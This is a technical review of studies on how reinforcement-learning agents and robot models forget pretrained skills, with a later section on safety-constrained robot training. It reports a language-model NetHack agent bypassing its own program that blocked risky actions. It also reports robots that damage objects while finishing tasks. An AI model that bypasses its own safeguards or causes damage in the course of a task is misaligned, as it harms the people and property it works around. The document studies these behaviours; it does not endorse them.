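NetHack is a dungeon game that most people find extremely hard. Each game has a newly generated dungeon of more than fifty levels, and one mistake can end the game. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a policy that other researchers had cloned from AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. The clone had learned from 115 billion recorded steps and scored about 5,200 points when playing a human monk, but it had missed much of the bot's long-term strategy. The bot explores many levels, while the clone rarely left the first one, which is an example of an imperfect cloning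 gap.

The team then trained the clone on the game's score. The table gives averages over 1,000 games at the end of training.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Clone, reward only | 647 | 1.02 |
| Clone, reward and elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Clone, reward and replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Clone, reward and kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

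When trained on reward alone, the clone lost nearly nine tenths of its score and ended up slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the clone's score. The kickstarting and replay penalties weren't enough without the clone's weights. Earlier researchers had applied them to randomly initialized networks and scored only 2,090 and 2,809, though their experiments probably differed in other ways too.

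To find out whether forgetting was responsible, the team ran a test that VPT lacked. They let AutoAscend play until it first reached the fourth level, saved 200 games at that point, and had each agent continue from them. They did the same for Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon where the player solves puzzles by pushing boxes. The agent trained on reward alone soon got worse at both, while it was rarely reaching either in training. Replay and kickstarting steadily improved play on the fourth level. Only replay reliably preserved the Sokoban skill, because the bot's recorded games include Sokoban and the kickstarted agent didn't go there early in training.

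This is much better evidence of forgetting than a stalled score, but the team kept the usual bonus for varied actions in the plain run and turned it off in the runs with a retention method. Because the bonus rewards randomness, it might account for a little of the decline.

### Newer NetHack agents

The kickstarted clone's score of 10,588 overstates its progress, since its average depth was still under three levels. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play the game without training them on it, choosing from 78 ready-made routines such as exploring or fighting. Those agents averaged 318 points, about a thirtieth of the clone's score, but reached an average depth of 2.88. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different rules, but it suggests that points are a poor way to compare different kinds of agent.

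*MaestroMotif* (2024) makes a similar criticism, reporting that high-scoring agents, including clones, don't play in the way the NetHack community values. Wołczyk and colleagues defend the score because the methods that earned more points in their runs nearly always did better on depth, gold and experience too. That is a good reason to trust their ranking, but the score still doesn't measure how close any agent is to finishing the game. According to *BALROG* (2024), a hand-coded bot was still the best NetHack agent at the end of that year.

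Agents can also make progress without imitation pretraining. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents from random weights for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. Their agent learns two behaviors, one that raises the score and one that restores health, and a controller that decides which to use and for how long. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning, and a version with extra rewards derived from a language model did better still. They call this the state of the art, but they didn't compare it with the kickstarted clone.

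Language-model agents can also keep what they learn in code and written rules, which further practice doesn't overwrite in the same way. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two NetHack games played by Claude Opus 5.5. Prayer in NetHack heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. The agent had a program that blocked risky prayers, but at an early checkpoint it prayed by sending the keystrokes directly and died with 576 points. At a later checkpoint, it followed a new written rule to pray only through the program and scored 25,822. Each score comes from a single game chosen as an example. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the program and died, so storing a lesson permanently doesn't ensure that an agent will use it.

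### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot with four jobs

Of the three pretrained policies that Wołczyk and colleagues used, only the NetHack policy was trained by imitation, and it imitated a bot. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning. Experiments with them test the general account of forgetting but provide less evidence about what happens to clones of people.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps and rarely earns any reward. The researchers trained a policy from the seventh room onward, then had it play from the first, which created a state coverage gap. Without protection against forgetting, the policy's success rate in the seventh room fell while it was learning the earlier rooms. The success rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its old level. Replaying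 more than 500 recorded episodes kept the skill steady and led to a higher final score. Elastic weight consolidation also kept the skill and sped up early learning, but its final score was lower than without protection.

Pretraining had also taught the agent something about exploring. Both fine-tuned versions quickly found their way out of the first room, which neither had seen before. The version with replay then visited a wider range of rooms than the other.

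In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two tasks every time but not the first two. With replay, the arm completed all four in 80 percent of episodes, which requires about 95 percent success at each stage. Episodic memory came second and elastic weight consolidation third. Plain fine-tuning was no better than training from random weights.

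After 100,000 steps, the unprotected arm's success rate on the last job had already fallen to zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the right movements. It eventually relearned the job in a different way.

Changing the order of the tasks gives the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. When the two familiar tasks came first, plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods, and sometimes slightly better. When they came last, Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much pretraining sped up relearning, on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 1 means immediate success. On the task of pushing an object around a wall, replay, one of the retention methods, scored 0.93 after one unfamiliar task and 0.97 after four. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 and 0 in the same two cases, and the 0.18 could have been due to chance.

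The new situations didn't have to be very different to cause forgetting. In another test, the first two jobs were copies of the last two with every sensor reading shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 did no harm, 0.1 caused partial forgetting, and 1 caused total forgetting. Replaying as few as 100 stored samples was enough to keep performance good in the main version of the task. Larger networks didn't clearly forget less, but the researchers tested none with more than a billion parameters, which many robot models have.

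### Why kickstarting works in only one of the three

Kickstarting gave the best result in NetHack and failed completely in the other two experiments. The NetHack clone had learned from complete games, so it played sensibly on the first level and had some competence on later ones. The penalty for departing from the clone's behavior applied wherever the agent went, so it remained useful as the agent got deeper into the dungeon.

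The robot policy had never seen a hammer, so its action probabilities in front of one were arbitrary, but kickstarting still penalized changes to them. If the policy gave the right movement a probability of 1 percent, raising that to 90 percent would produce a KL divergence of about 2.2 every time the arm faced the hammer. The penalty also did nothing to preserve the skill worth keeping, because the arm wasn't yet reaching the stages that needed it. Replay uses stored states only from those later stages, so the arm can learn to hammer freely while it practices what it already knows.

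In NetHack, a weakness of replay is that it rehearses situations from the bot's games, while the agent's own mistakes lead it into different ones. Some of kickstarting's lead may also have come from its schedule, because the weight on its penalty halved about every 35,000 training steps while replay's weight stayed constant.

### When to let go of the old policy

Protecting the clone's skills can also preserve its faults. In the hammer example, the divergence is 2.2 whether the agent is correcting a mistake or abandoning a good habit, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. In NetHack, staying on the first level was one of the clone's worst faults, and kickstarting penalized the agent for taking the stairs more often than the clone did. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can do harm when the pretrained policy is poor.

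*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple rule for deciding what to protect. The rule compares the pretrained policy's average reward with that of the recordings it learned from. Training should stay close to the policy if the policy does better, and keep using the recordings if they do better, as when a clone's errors keep it from finishing a long task. The tests covered 63 settings in simulated walking, mazes and manipulation, with behavioral cloning as one of three pretraining methods. The rule's prediction was right in 45 settings and backwards in 3. It worked well when the policy and recordings clearly differed in reward, and poorly in the eight settings where they were about equal.

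Even when the pretrained policy was better than the recordings, strongly protecting it was usually a mistake. In 27 of 32 such settings, the best way to stay close to the policy was to let it play for 5,000 steps before changing any weights. A continuing penalty for moving away from the policy did better only when the policy was already nearly as good as possible. In 13 of the 23 settings where the recordings were better, wiping the network and starting again with the recordings mixed in worked better than keeping the pretrained weights.

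Li, Ni and colleagues also found that some of the damage starts in a second network, separate from the policy. The algorithms they used train this network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. When the policy was worse than the recordings and training stopped using them, the network's estimates for the recorded situations became very inaccurate. The penalties in the NetHack experiment protected only the policy.

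NetHack itself doesn't fit their rule well. The clone plays worse than the bot, so by their rule, replaying the bot's games should work better, but kickstarting toward the clone scored higher. The difference in schedules could explain this, and so could differences between the methods the two teams tested.

Others have dropped the KL penalty or varied it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a robot navigation policy whose reward improved more without the penalty, probably because the policy could adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in its pretraining data. The developers protected its older skills by freezing the image-processing part of the network and the lower layers of the path-planning part. PPO-style limits on each update kept training stable. Freezing relies on the faults being in the layers left trainable. The forgetting experiments give some support for this, since the later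 layers of the robot arm's policy changed most during fine-tuning.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trained a language model on problems with eight-digit numbers, using a penalty designed to allow more exploration at the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. The model learned to get these tokens right and kept doing so, but under a standard penalty it often returned to its original probabilities. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) instead uses the original model to make small corrections to the new model's outputs. The constraint tightens when the outputs get worse and loosens when they improve. In dialogue and programming tasks, this allowed much higher rewards without a loss of stability.

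An adaptive constraint of this kind can respond only to damage that appears in the agent's current behavior. Solving Sokoban earns no immediate points in NetHack, but it gives the player equipment that matters much later. An agent that is still on the first level could completely lose the ability to solve Sokoban while its score rises.

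## What robot models forget, and why measurements disagree

Robot models that contain a language model can lose abilities at two points. When developers turn a vision-language model into a robot policy by training it to imitate demonstrations, the model may lose its ability to describe pictures and answer questions. When the policy later learns new tasks, it may lose earlier robot skills. Studies from 2026 report near-total loss at the first point and, under some conditions, almost none at the second.

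If cloning wipes out most of what the vision-language model knew, that knowledge can't explain much of the range of things the robot can do afterwards.

### From vision-language model to robot policy

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models, with three and four billion parameters, on robot demonstrations and tracked their scores on four tests of visual understanding during training. In one of these tests, POPE, the model has to say whether a given object is in a picture. The larger model, Qwen3-VL, scored 88.87 percent on POPE before robot training and 0.04 percent after. Mixing in an equal amount of visual questions and answers didn't prevent the decline, although those results appear only in a chart.

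A score of 0.04 percent is too low to be a simple measure of lost knowledge. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, split evenly between the two, and Yu and colleagues don't specify how they scored them. If the score is accuracy, a model that recognized nothing but answered at random would get about 50 percent, so this one must have almost stopped giving valid answers. If the score is F1, another common measure for POPE, a model that always said "no" would get zero no matter how well it could see. Either way, the model may still recognize far more than its score suggests.

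As with OpenVLA, training on robot data alone does nothing to keep the model's text sensible. The decline in the mixed version is harder to explain this way, because half of that version's data trained it to answer questions. Its decline is therefore better evidence of real damage, and knowing the size of that decline would be useful.

To preserve the original model's knowledge, Yu and colleagues gave the robot two copies of that model. One copy stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and can read the frozen copy's internal representations at every layer. They compared this design with one in which both copies were trainable and with an ordinary robot model that had a single copy. The table shows average success rates (%) on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

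| Robot model | Built on Qwen2.5-VL | Built on Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable copy | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Two trainable copies | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| One frozen and one trainable copy | 58.4 | 64.5 |

Adding a frozen copy helped more than adding a trainable copy of the same size, so extra size can't explain the whole gain. This suggests that robot training damages something useful for control. But the gain is modest compared with the collapse on POPE, and a single trainable copy still completed more than half the attempts. On a physical arm trained to pick up red, green and blue blocks, the two-copy robot picked up a yellow block in 15 of 30 trials and the ordinary robot in 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

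### Putting the original weights back

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, measured the same kind of loss in π0.5 and π0-FAST, two robot models built on Google's PaliGemma. π0-FAST writes its actions as tokens, much as RT-2 does. They then tried to recover the lost abilities by combining the robot models' weights with PaliGemma's.

Simply averaging the two sets of weights works badly, so they separated the changes that robot training had made. For each weight matrix, they subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot's and used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to split the difference into components ordered by size. The merged matrix is

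$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its direction, and $\alpha_k$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha_k$ to 0 undoes that part of the robot training, and setting it to 1 keeps all of it. The researchers learned about 380,000 of these coefficients from 5,000 examples of the robot's own actions and 5,000 captions by PaliGemma. This took three hours on one GPU, and neither model's weights changed.

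The table shows how closely captions match those written by people, the percentage of visual questions answered correctly, and the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO robot tasks.

| Model | Captions | Visual questions | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80 |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91 |
| Equal average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST | 8.3 | 21.7 | 0 |
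| Merged π0-FAST | 18.6 | 28.9 | 71 |
| Merged π0.5 | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90 |

The merged π0.5 regained most of the lost language ability and did almost as well as the original robot model on these robot tasks. It did somewhat worse than the original on three harder kitchen tasks. For example, it opened a fridge 65 percent of the time instead of 71.

Merging shows that one set of weights can support both language and robot control, so learning to control the robot didn't require losing so much language. It can't show that the knowledge had been in the robot model all along, because merging puts PaliGemma's own weights back.

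The learned coefficients suggest where the damage was. For π0.5, they averaged zero for the 200 largest components and rose to about 0.8 among much smaller ones. So the robot could do without the largest changes from its training, but its skill depended on many small ones. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the largest components, captions recovered with 16, but robot success passed 90 percent only with 1,024. They take this as further evidence that the changes affecting language are concentrated in a few directions. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because they reset every omitted component to its value in PaliGemma, which already writes good captions.

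Some failed answers hint at what the robot models retained. Shown a kitchen scene, π0.5 sometimes produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but no sentence. Such answers score low on a measure that compares captions word for word. In other cases, π0.5 produced gibberish or repeated one word, so it probably lost more than grammar.

A more direct test would freeze the robot model and train a small classifier on its internal activations to answer POPE's questions. If the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on the original model's activations, most of the visual knowledge would still be there. Neither team reports such a test, so we don't know how much of the loss is erased knowledge and how much is a lost ability to answer.

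How a robot represents its actions may also matter. Aissi and colleagues cite *Actions as Language*, by Hancock and colleagues (2025), which matches the representation of actions to the model's language training. The network may need to change less to describe movements in ordinary words than to learn hundreds of arbitrary codes. That reasoning fits the results with π0-FAST, which recovered less language than π0.5. Aissi and colleagues suspect this is because π0-FAST produces words and actions through the same output.

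### Learning new tasks by imitation

The second kind of loss concerns robot skills. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks, one task after another. They compared π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, which each have about three billion parameters, with policies of 15 to 26 million parameters trained from scratch.

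Their measure of forgetting starts from how well the robot does a task just after learning it. For task $k$ in a sequence of $K$ tasks, the loss is

$$F_k=s_k(k)-\frac{s_k(k+1)+\dots+s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

where $s_k(j)$ is the success rate on task $k$ after the robot has learned task $j$. If a robot opens a drawer 90 percent of the time after practice, then 60 and 30 percent after learning two more tasks, it has lost 30 and then 60 points, for an average of 45. A negative value means that later training improved the old skill.

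The resistance to forgetting claimed in the paper's title depends on replay. In the main experiment, the researchers kept about 20 percent of the data from each earlier task, and these stored examples made up half of what the robot trained on. The table shows how many percentage points the robot lost on average, across three groups of tasks, as the researchers reduced the stored data.

| Data kept from each earlier task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer | Small diffusion policy |
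|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| 2 percent | 12 | 18 | 46 | 52 |
| 0.2 percent | 58 | 75 | 71 | 78 |

With a modest amount of old data, the large models forget much less than the small ones, but with almost none they forget most of what they learned. The raw figures also make good learners look worse, because a robot that falls from 90 percent to zero loses more points than one that falls from 40 percent to zero.

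Without any replay, π0 lost 70 points on LIBERO-Object and GR00T lost 75. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights, hardly helped. Each LIBERO-Object task consists of putting a different grocery item into the same basket, so similarity between tasks isn't enough to prevent forgetting under imitation.

Protecting the language model is not enough to prevent forgetting. GR00T's vision and language components stayed frozen, so all its forgetting must have come from changes in the part that produces actions. In π0, training could change both parts. Liu and colleagues tested them separately by combining components saved before and after training on a new task, and found that the updated vision-language component reduced performance on the old task more than the updated action component did. Where forgetting happens therefore depends partly on which parts engineers allow to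 change.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the lost skills were really gone. They took the vision-language component of a π0 model that had forgotten a task and retrained the robot on all of that task's demonstrations. The robot regained its previous best performance in 6 to 11 percent of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed between a third and nearly twice its original number. So π0 had kept something useful for the old task even after it could no longer perform the task. The same kind of test would work for language, by measuring how quickly a robot model relearns to answer questions.

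Pretraining and size both seem to help models resist forgetting. With 20 percent replay, a π0 trained from random weights forgot no more than a pretrained one. But it also learned less, succeeding on 66 percent of attempts at new tasks, compared with 86 percent for the pretrained model and 90 percent for one that started from the vision-language model without robot pretraining. Robot pretraining helped limit forgetting mainly when there was less old data. Among models trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points and the largest lost none.

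### Learning new tasks from reward

Reward training without replay gave a very different result. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter relative of OpenVLA, on sequences of LIBERO tasks, one task at a time, without returning to earlier ones. They also tested it on tasks left out of the sequence, to see whether it kept the general skill it started with.

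The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R$ is its reward, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. When all eight succeed, there are no differences left to learn from. A robot that has mastered a task therefore has little reason to keep changing.

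The researchers used low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

A rank-32 correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

On the three groups of tasks, the robot's average success rose by 7 to 38 points, and its average loss on earlier tasks was at most 1 point. Success on the left-out tasks also rose, by 3 to 6 points. The result held when the researchers changed the task order, the lighting or the robot's position. In a longer sequence of 30 tasks, the robot still retained most of what it had learned. The researchers found similarly little forgetting with OpenVLA in another simulator and with π0 in simulated kitchens.

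The methods that had protected the NetHack clone from forgetting were of little use here. On LIBERO-Spatial, where every task is to move a black bowl onto a plate, plain reward training ended with 81 percent success. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 66 percent, because it restricted new learning and there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Replaying expert demonstrations gave 80 percent.

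Forgetting returned when Hu and colleagues changed any of three parts of the method. They ran these tests only on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Version | Success before | Success after | Points lost on earlier tasks | Change on left-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reward, LoRA | 57 | 81 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Imitation instead of reward | 57 | 30 | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Policy with 12 million parameters | 67 | 13 | 11.4 | −56.2 |
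| Reward without LoRA | 57 | 7 | 40.9 | −51.5 |

A standard measure of forgetting can be misleading. The small policy's success fell from 67 to 13 percent, but its measured forgetting was only 11 points. The measure counts only what a robot loses after it has learned each task, and this policy seems to have learned very little. Both the small policy and the version without LoRA ended up much worse even at the tasks they had practiced, which could mean that reward training became unstable, rather than that new skills displaced old ones. The imitation version is a clearer case of forgetting, because it lost so much after learning each task.

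### Distance from the starting policy

One explanation for the difference between imitation and reward training is RL's Razor, from a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. There are usually many ways to do a new task, and reward training tends to find one close to what the policy already does. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper also found that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

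Suppose a robot tries to open a drawer. It pulls the handle from above in 20 percent of attempts and from below in 1 percent, and both methods always work. The other 79 percent of attempts fail. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the two methods in their original ratio, at about 95 and 5 percent. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log(1/0.21)$, or 1.56. If reward training instead makes the robot always pull from above, the divergence is 1.61, only slightly higher.

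Now suppose the robot learns by copying a demonstrator who always pulls from below. It also ends up succeeding every time, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.61, so imitation has changed the robot's behavior much more than the other form of training did.

The training updates explain why. For imitation and reward, the directions in which they move the weights are

$$g_{\text{imitation}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

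$$g_{\text{reward}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

In the first, the actions come from the demonstrations $D$, even if the policy was very unlikely to choose them. In the second, they come from the policy (on-policy data), and the advantage $A$ determines whether each becomes more or less likely, so reward training can't suddenly favor an action that the policy almost never tries.

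This is only a tendency, because many small changes over a long run can take a policy far from its starting point. The NetHack clone also learned from its own actions, yet it lost nearly nine tenths of its score. A policy may also stay close to its old behavior on the task it practices while changing a great deal elsewhere, as in the toy examples of forgetting.

Hu and colleagues' own results also limit the explanation, because reward training without LoRA used on-policy data and still went badly wrong. They contrast this with three studies of language models in which, by their account, on-policy training was enough to limit forgetting: RL's Razor, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai and colleagues, 2026).

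Replacing reward with imitation changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't establish that on-policy data is what protects the robot's old skills. A robot trained with reward also learns from failures, and it gets much less information from each episode. An episode that reveals only success or failure provides at most one bit, so Hu and colleagues' 50,000 practice episodes provided at most 50,000 bits, while each demonstration specifies an action at every step. Reward training may preserve old skills partly because it gives the robot less new information.

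Training a robot to imitate its own successful attempts would help separate these explanations. Like reward training, this method would use the robot's own actions, but it would leave out the failures. If the robot forgot as little as it does with reward training, on-policy data would be the likely reason.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Yu and colleagues and Aissi and colleagues tested whether robot models could still describe images and answer questions, while the two studies of task sequences tested whether the robots could still move objects. A robot can get much worse at answering questions without getting any worse at moving objects. The first two studies also measured losses from the original conversion of a vision-language model into a robot model, which usually takes a lot of imitation. The sequence studies started after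 that conversion, so they didn't count the losses it had already caused.

The two sequence studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found severe forgetting when a large robot model learned new tasks by imitation without data from earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues prevented it by replaying that data, and Hu and colleagues by training on reward with LoRA.

LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Liu and colleagues used it for the language and action parts of π0, which still forgot heavily without replay. But in Hu and colleagues' reward training, removing LoRA was disastrous, so its benefit there is well supported, at least on one group of tasks.

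It is less clear why LoRA helps. A low rank is apparently not necessary, because raising it from 32 to 512 increased the average loss on earlier tasks only from 0.3 to 0.6 points. At rank 512, the average layer's change had about the same effective rank as in full fine-tuning, which lost 40.9 points. Hu and colleagues note that full fine-tuning changed some layers in far more directions than others. Its changes were also about ten times as large overall by one standard measure. Either difference could explain why LoRA forgets less. Full fine-tuning with a limit on the total size of the change would show whether size alone is responsible.

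The evidence on model size is similarly mixed. Hu and colleagues' small policy differed from OpenVLA-OFT in more than its number of parameters, so its collapse can't be attributed to size alone. Liu and colleagues' models trained from scratch provide a cleaner comparison. The larger ones forgot less, but they were tested only with imitation learning and replay.

Hu and colleagues suggest that large networks can change in so many directions that an update for one task rarely disturbs another. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.0003 for 12 million parameters and 0.00001 for seven billion. Both are too small for chance overlap to explain why the small policy failed, and updates for related tasks aren't random directions anyway.

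They also measured how strongly the new task's updates affected weights that mattered for pretraining. The average was 0.16 in the small policy and 0.02 in the large model, which fits their explanation. But they scaled each weight's importance relative to that of the most important weight in its network, so one unusually important weight in the large model could make its average look low. The measurement would be more convincing if it also predicted which tasks a given model forgets.

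None of these studies varied only the similarity of the tasks. Similarity probably makes forgetting less likely in reward training, since a robot that practices moving one bowl is also practicing much of what it needs to move the others. However, there was also no average loss on the more varied long tasks, which required several steps. NetHack requires a wider range of skills than any of these sequences, but its clone also differed from the robot models in size and training method, and it had no language model.

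In the sequence studies, every large model pretrained by imitation also had pretrained vision or language components, and the π0 that started from random weights had neither kind of pretraining. The results therefore don't show whether imitation alone makes an agent resistant to forgetting. The Minecraft clone from VPT would be a useful test because it has never learned from text. Researchers could repeat its reward training without a KL penalty, once with LoRA and once with all its weights trainable, and check at intervals whether it can still make a wooden pickaxe. If LoRA preserved that skill while the agent learned to chop trees, the protection would not depend on language.

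## Whether safe conduct carries over to new situations

An agent that keeps all its skills through further training may still break things while using them. A few recent studies that count damage as well as completed tasks show that training can make a robot much more careful, even in unfamiliar places. But they rarely test kinds of restraint the robot hasn't practiced.

### A limit on damage during reward training

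In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to find objects, pick them up, or do both. They started with SPOC, a policy trained to imitate expert recordings in simulated homes. SPOC processes instructions with a pretrained text encoder and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimeters or reaching toward an object with its arm.

During reward training, the robot also incurred a cost of 1 for each unsafe event. These events included getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner, hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, knocking over fragile items near its target, tipping a precariously placed object, and touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove. The *SafeVLA* project page describes a robot without this training that had to fetch a bowl. It pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls, repeatedly hit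 a drawer with its arm, and then completed the task.

The training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r$ whose expected cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $b$:

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le b$$

In practice, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda J_c$ from the reward and keeps adjusting the price $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big)$$

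Suppose the limit is 2.3 and the robot's cost averages 10. With the researchers' step size of $\alpha=0.035$, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.27. After four updates, a unit of cost cancels slightly more than a unit of reward. Once the average cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls too.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same clone on task reward alone, and with a version that subtracts a penalty for unsafe events. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the average cost per episode.

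| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 43 / 13.5 | 86 / 10.3 | 14 / 14.0 |
| Task reward (FLaRe) | 82 / 12.4 | 91 / 7.1 | 61 / 43.4 |
| Task reward with penalty | 75 / 4.8 | 92 / 7.5 | 45 / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87 / 1.9 | 93 / 0.4 | 64 / 8.1 |

On the combined task, FLaRe made the cloned policy four times as successful but tripled its safety violations. Part of the increase in violations may come from persistence, since a robot that gives up early has fewer chances to hit things.

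SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks is 83.58 percent below FLaRe's, which is the paper's headline figure. The researchers had set the limit at 20 percent of FLaRe's cost, so they were asking for a reduction of about 80 percent. The robot met that limit without becoming less successful, which is more informative than the size of the reduction.

A limit on the average cost still permits bad episodes, since an average of 2 could mean one episode in ten with a cost of 20. SafeVLA eliminated the most extreme episodes in its tests, but *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes this type of training for leaving some violations or making robots too cautious. ShieldVLA instead trains the robot to pursue reward where it can stay safe and to recover when it gets close to danger. It reports 57 percent lower cost on average and a success rate 13 points above SafeVLA's. *VLSA* (2025) objects that penalties during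 training set no hard limit on what a robot does afterwards, and adds a separate layer to enforce one.

### How far the robot's caution extended

All of SafeVLA's test houses were new to the robot. When Zhang and colleagues also changed the colors, lighting or materials, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 1.9 to 2.9 for finding objects, from 0.4 to 0.9 for picking them up, and from 8.1 or 9.0 (the paper gives both) to 11.1 for the combined task. These increases are sizable in relative terms, but the costs remained far below FLaRe's in houses without these changes.

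The robot did even better in a collection of 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals. Its average cost there was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe and 14.4 for the clone, and it succeeded about as often as FLaRe. This is good evidence that its safe behavior wasn't tied to the homes it had trained in.

But most of that caution consisted of not bumping into things. Corners and blind spots accounted for 96 percent of FLaRe's cost. In the dangerous equipment category, which depends most on knowing what an object is, SafeVLA's cost was 0.065 per episode, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe and 0.218 for the clone. Such events were too rare to show that SafeVLA was worse than FLaRe, but these figures don't support the paper's claim of a clear improvement in all five categories.

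Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to look for unsafe behavior outside the original five categories, and it suggested new categories such as hitting walls, getting stuck in doorways and mishandling electrical appliances. In tests on these, SafeVLA's cost was 0.5, against 11.1 for FLaRe. This is weak evidence that restraint spreads to new hazards, because the original five categories covered 95 to 100 percent of the violations in each new one. The robot had therefore already received costs for nearly all of this behavior under other names.

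Changing the training gives a better test of whether caution carries over. The researchers gave one robot the same kind of safety training in simple one-room scenes, without the hazardous arrangements. On the full test of finding objects, its cost was 5.0, compared with 1.9 for SafeVLA and 12.4 for FLaRe. Some caution seems to have carried over from the simple rooms, but practice among varied hazards produced much more. This resembles the results on skill, where varied practice also broadened what robots could do. It is hard to separate the effect of removing the hazards from that of simplifying the rooms, because both changed together.

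In another set of tests, where the robot had almost no chance of completing its task, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7. Zhang and colleagues say that their robot often searched cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving, which is sensible when nothing it does will help. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a low cost can mean either a safer route or an episode that ended early, and recommends reporting cost together with task completion and episode length.

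None of this shows that imitation pretraining helped the caution carry over to new situations. The paper includes one agent trained from scratch on reward alone, which could only find objects. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with a safety cost of 9.2, so it did less damage than FLaRe, which had started from a clone. But the two agents also differed in other ways, and neither had safety training. Measuring what imitation contributes would require two matched agents trained with the same safety costs, only one of which started from a clone.

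### Recognizing a hazard and avoiding it

A robot could know that a glass will break and still knock it off the table. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests only the knowledge. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark along with "constitutions", sets of written rules meant to improve a model's safety judgments. The first *Gemini Robotics* report (2025) scores models by how often their judgments of what is safe agree with people's. Its reasoning model, which had further training on questions of this kind, did about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of the relevant knowledge was evidently present without that training.

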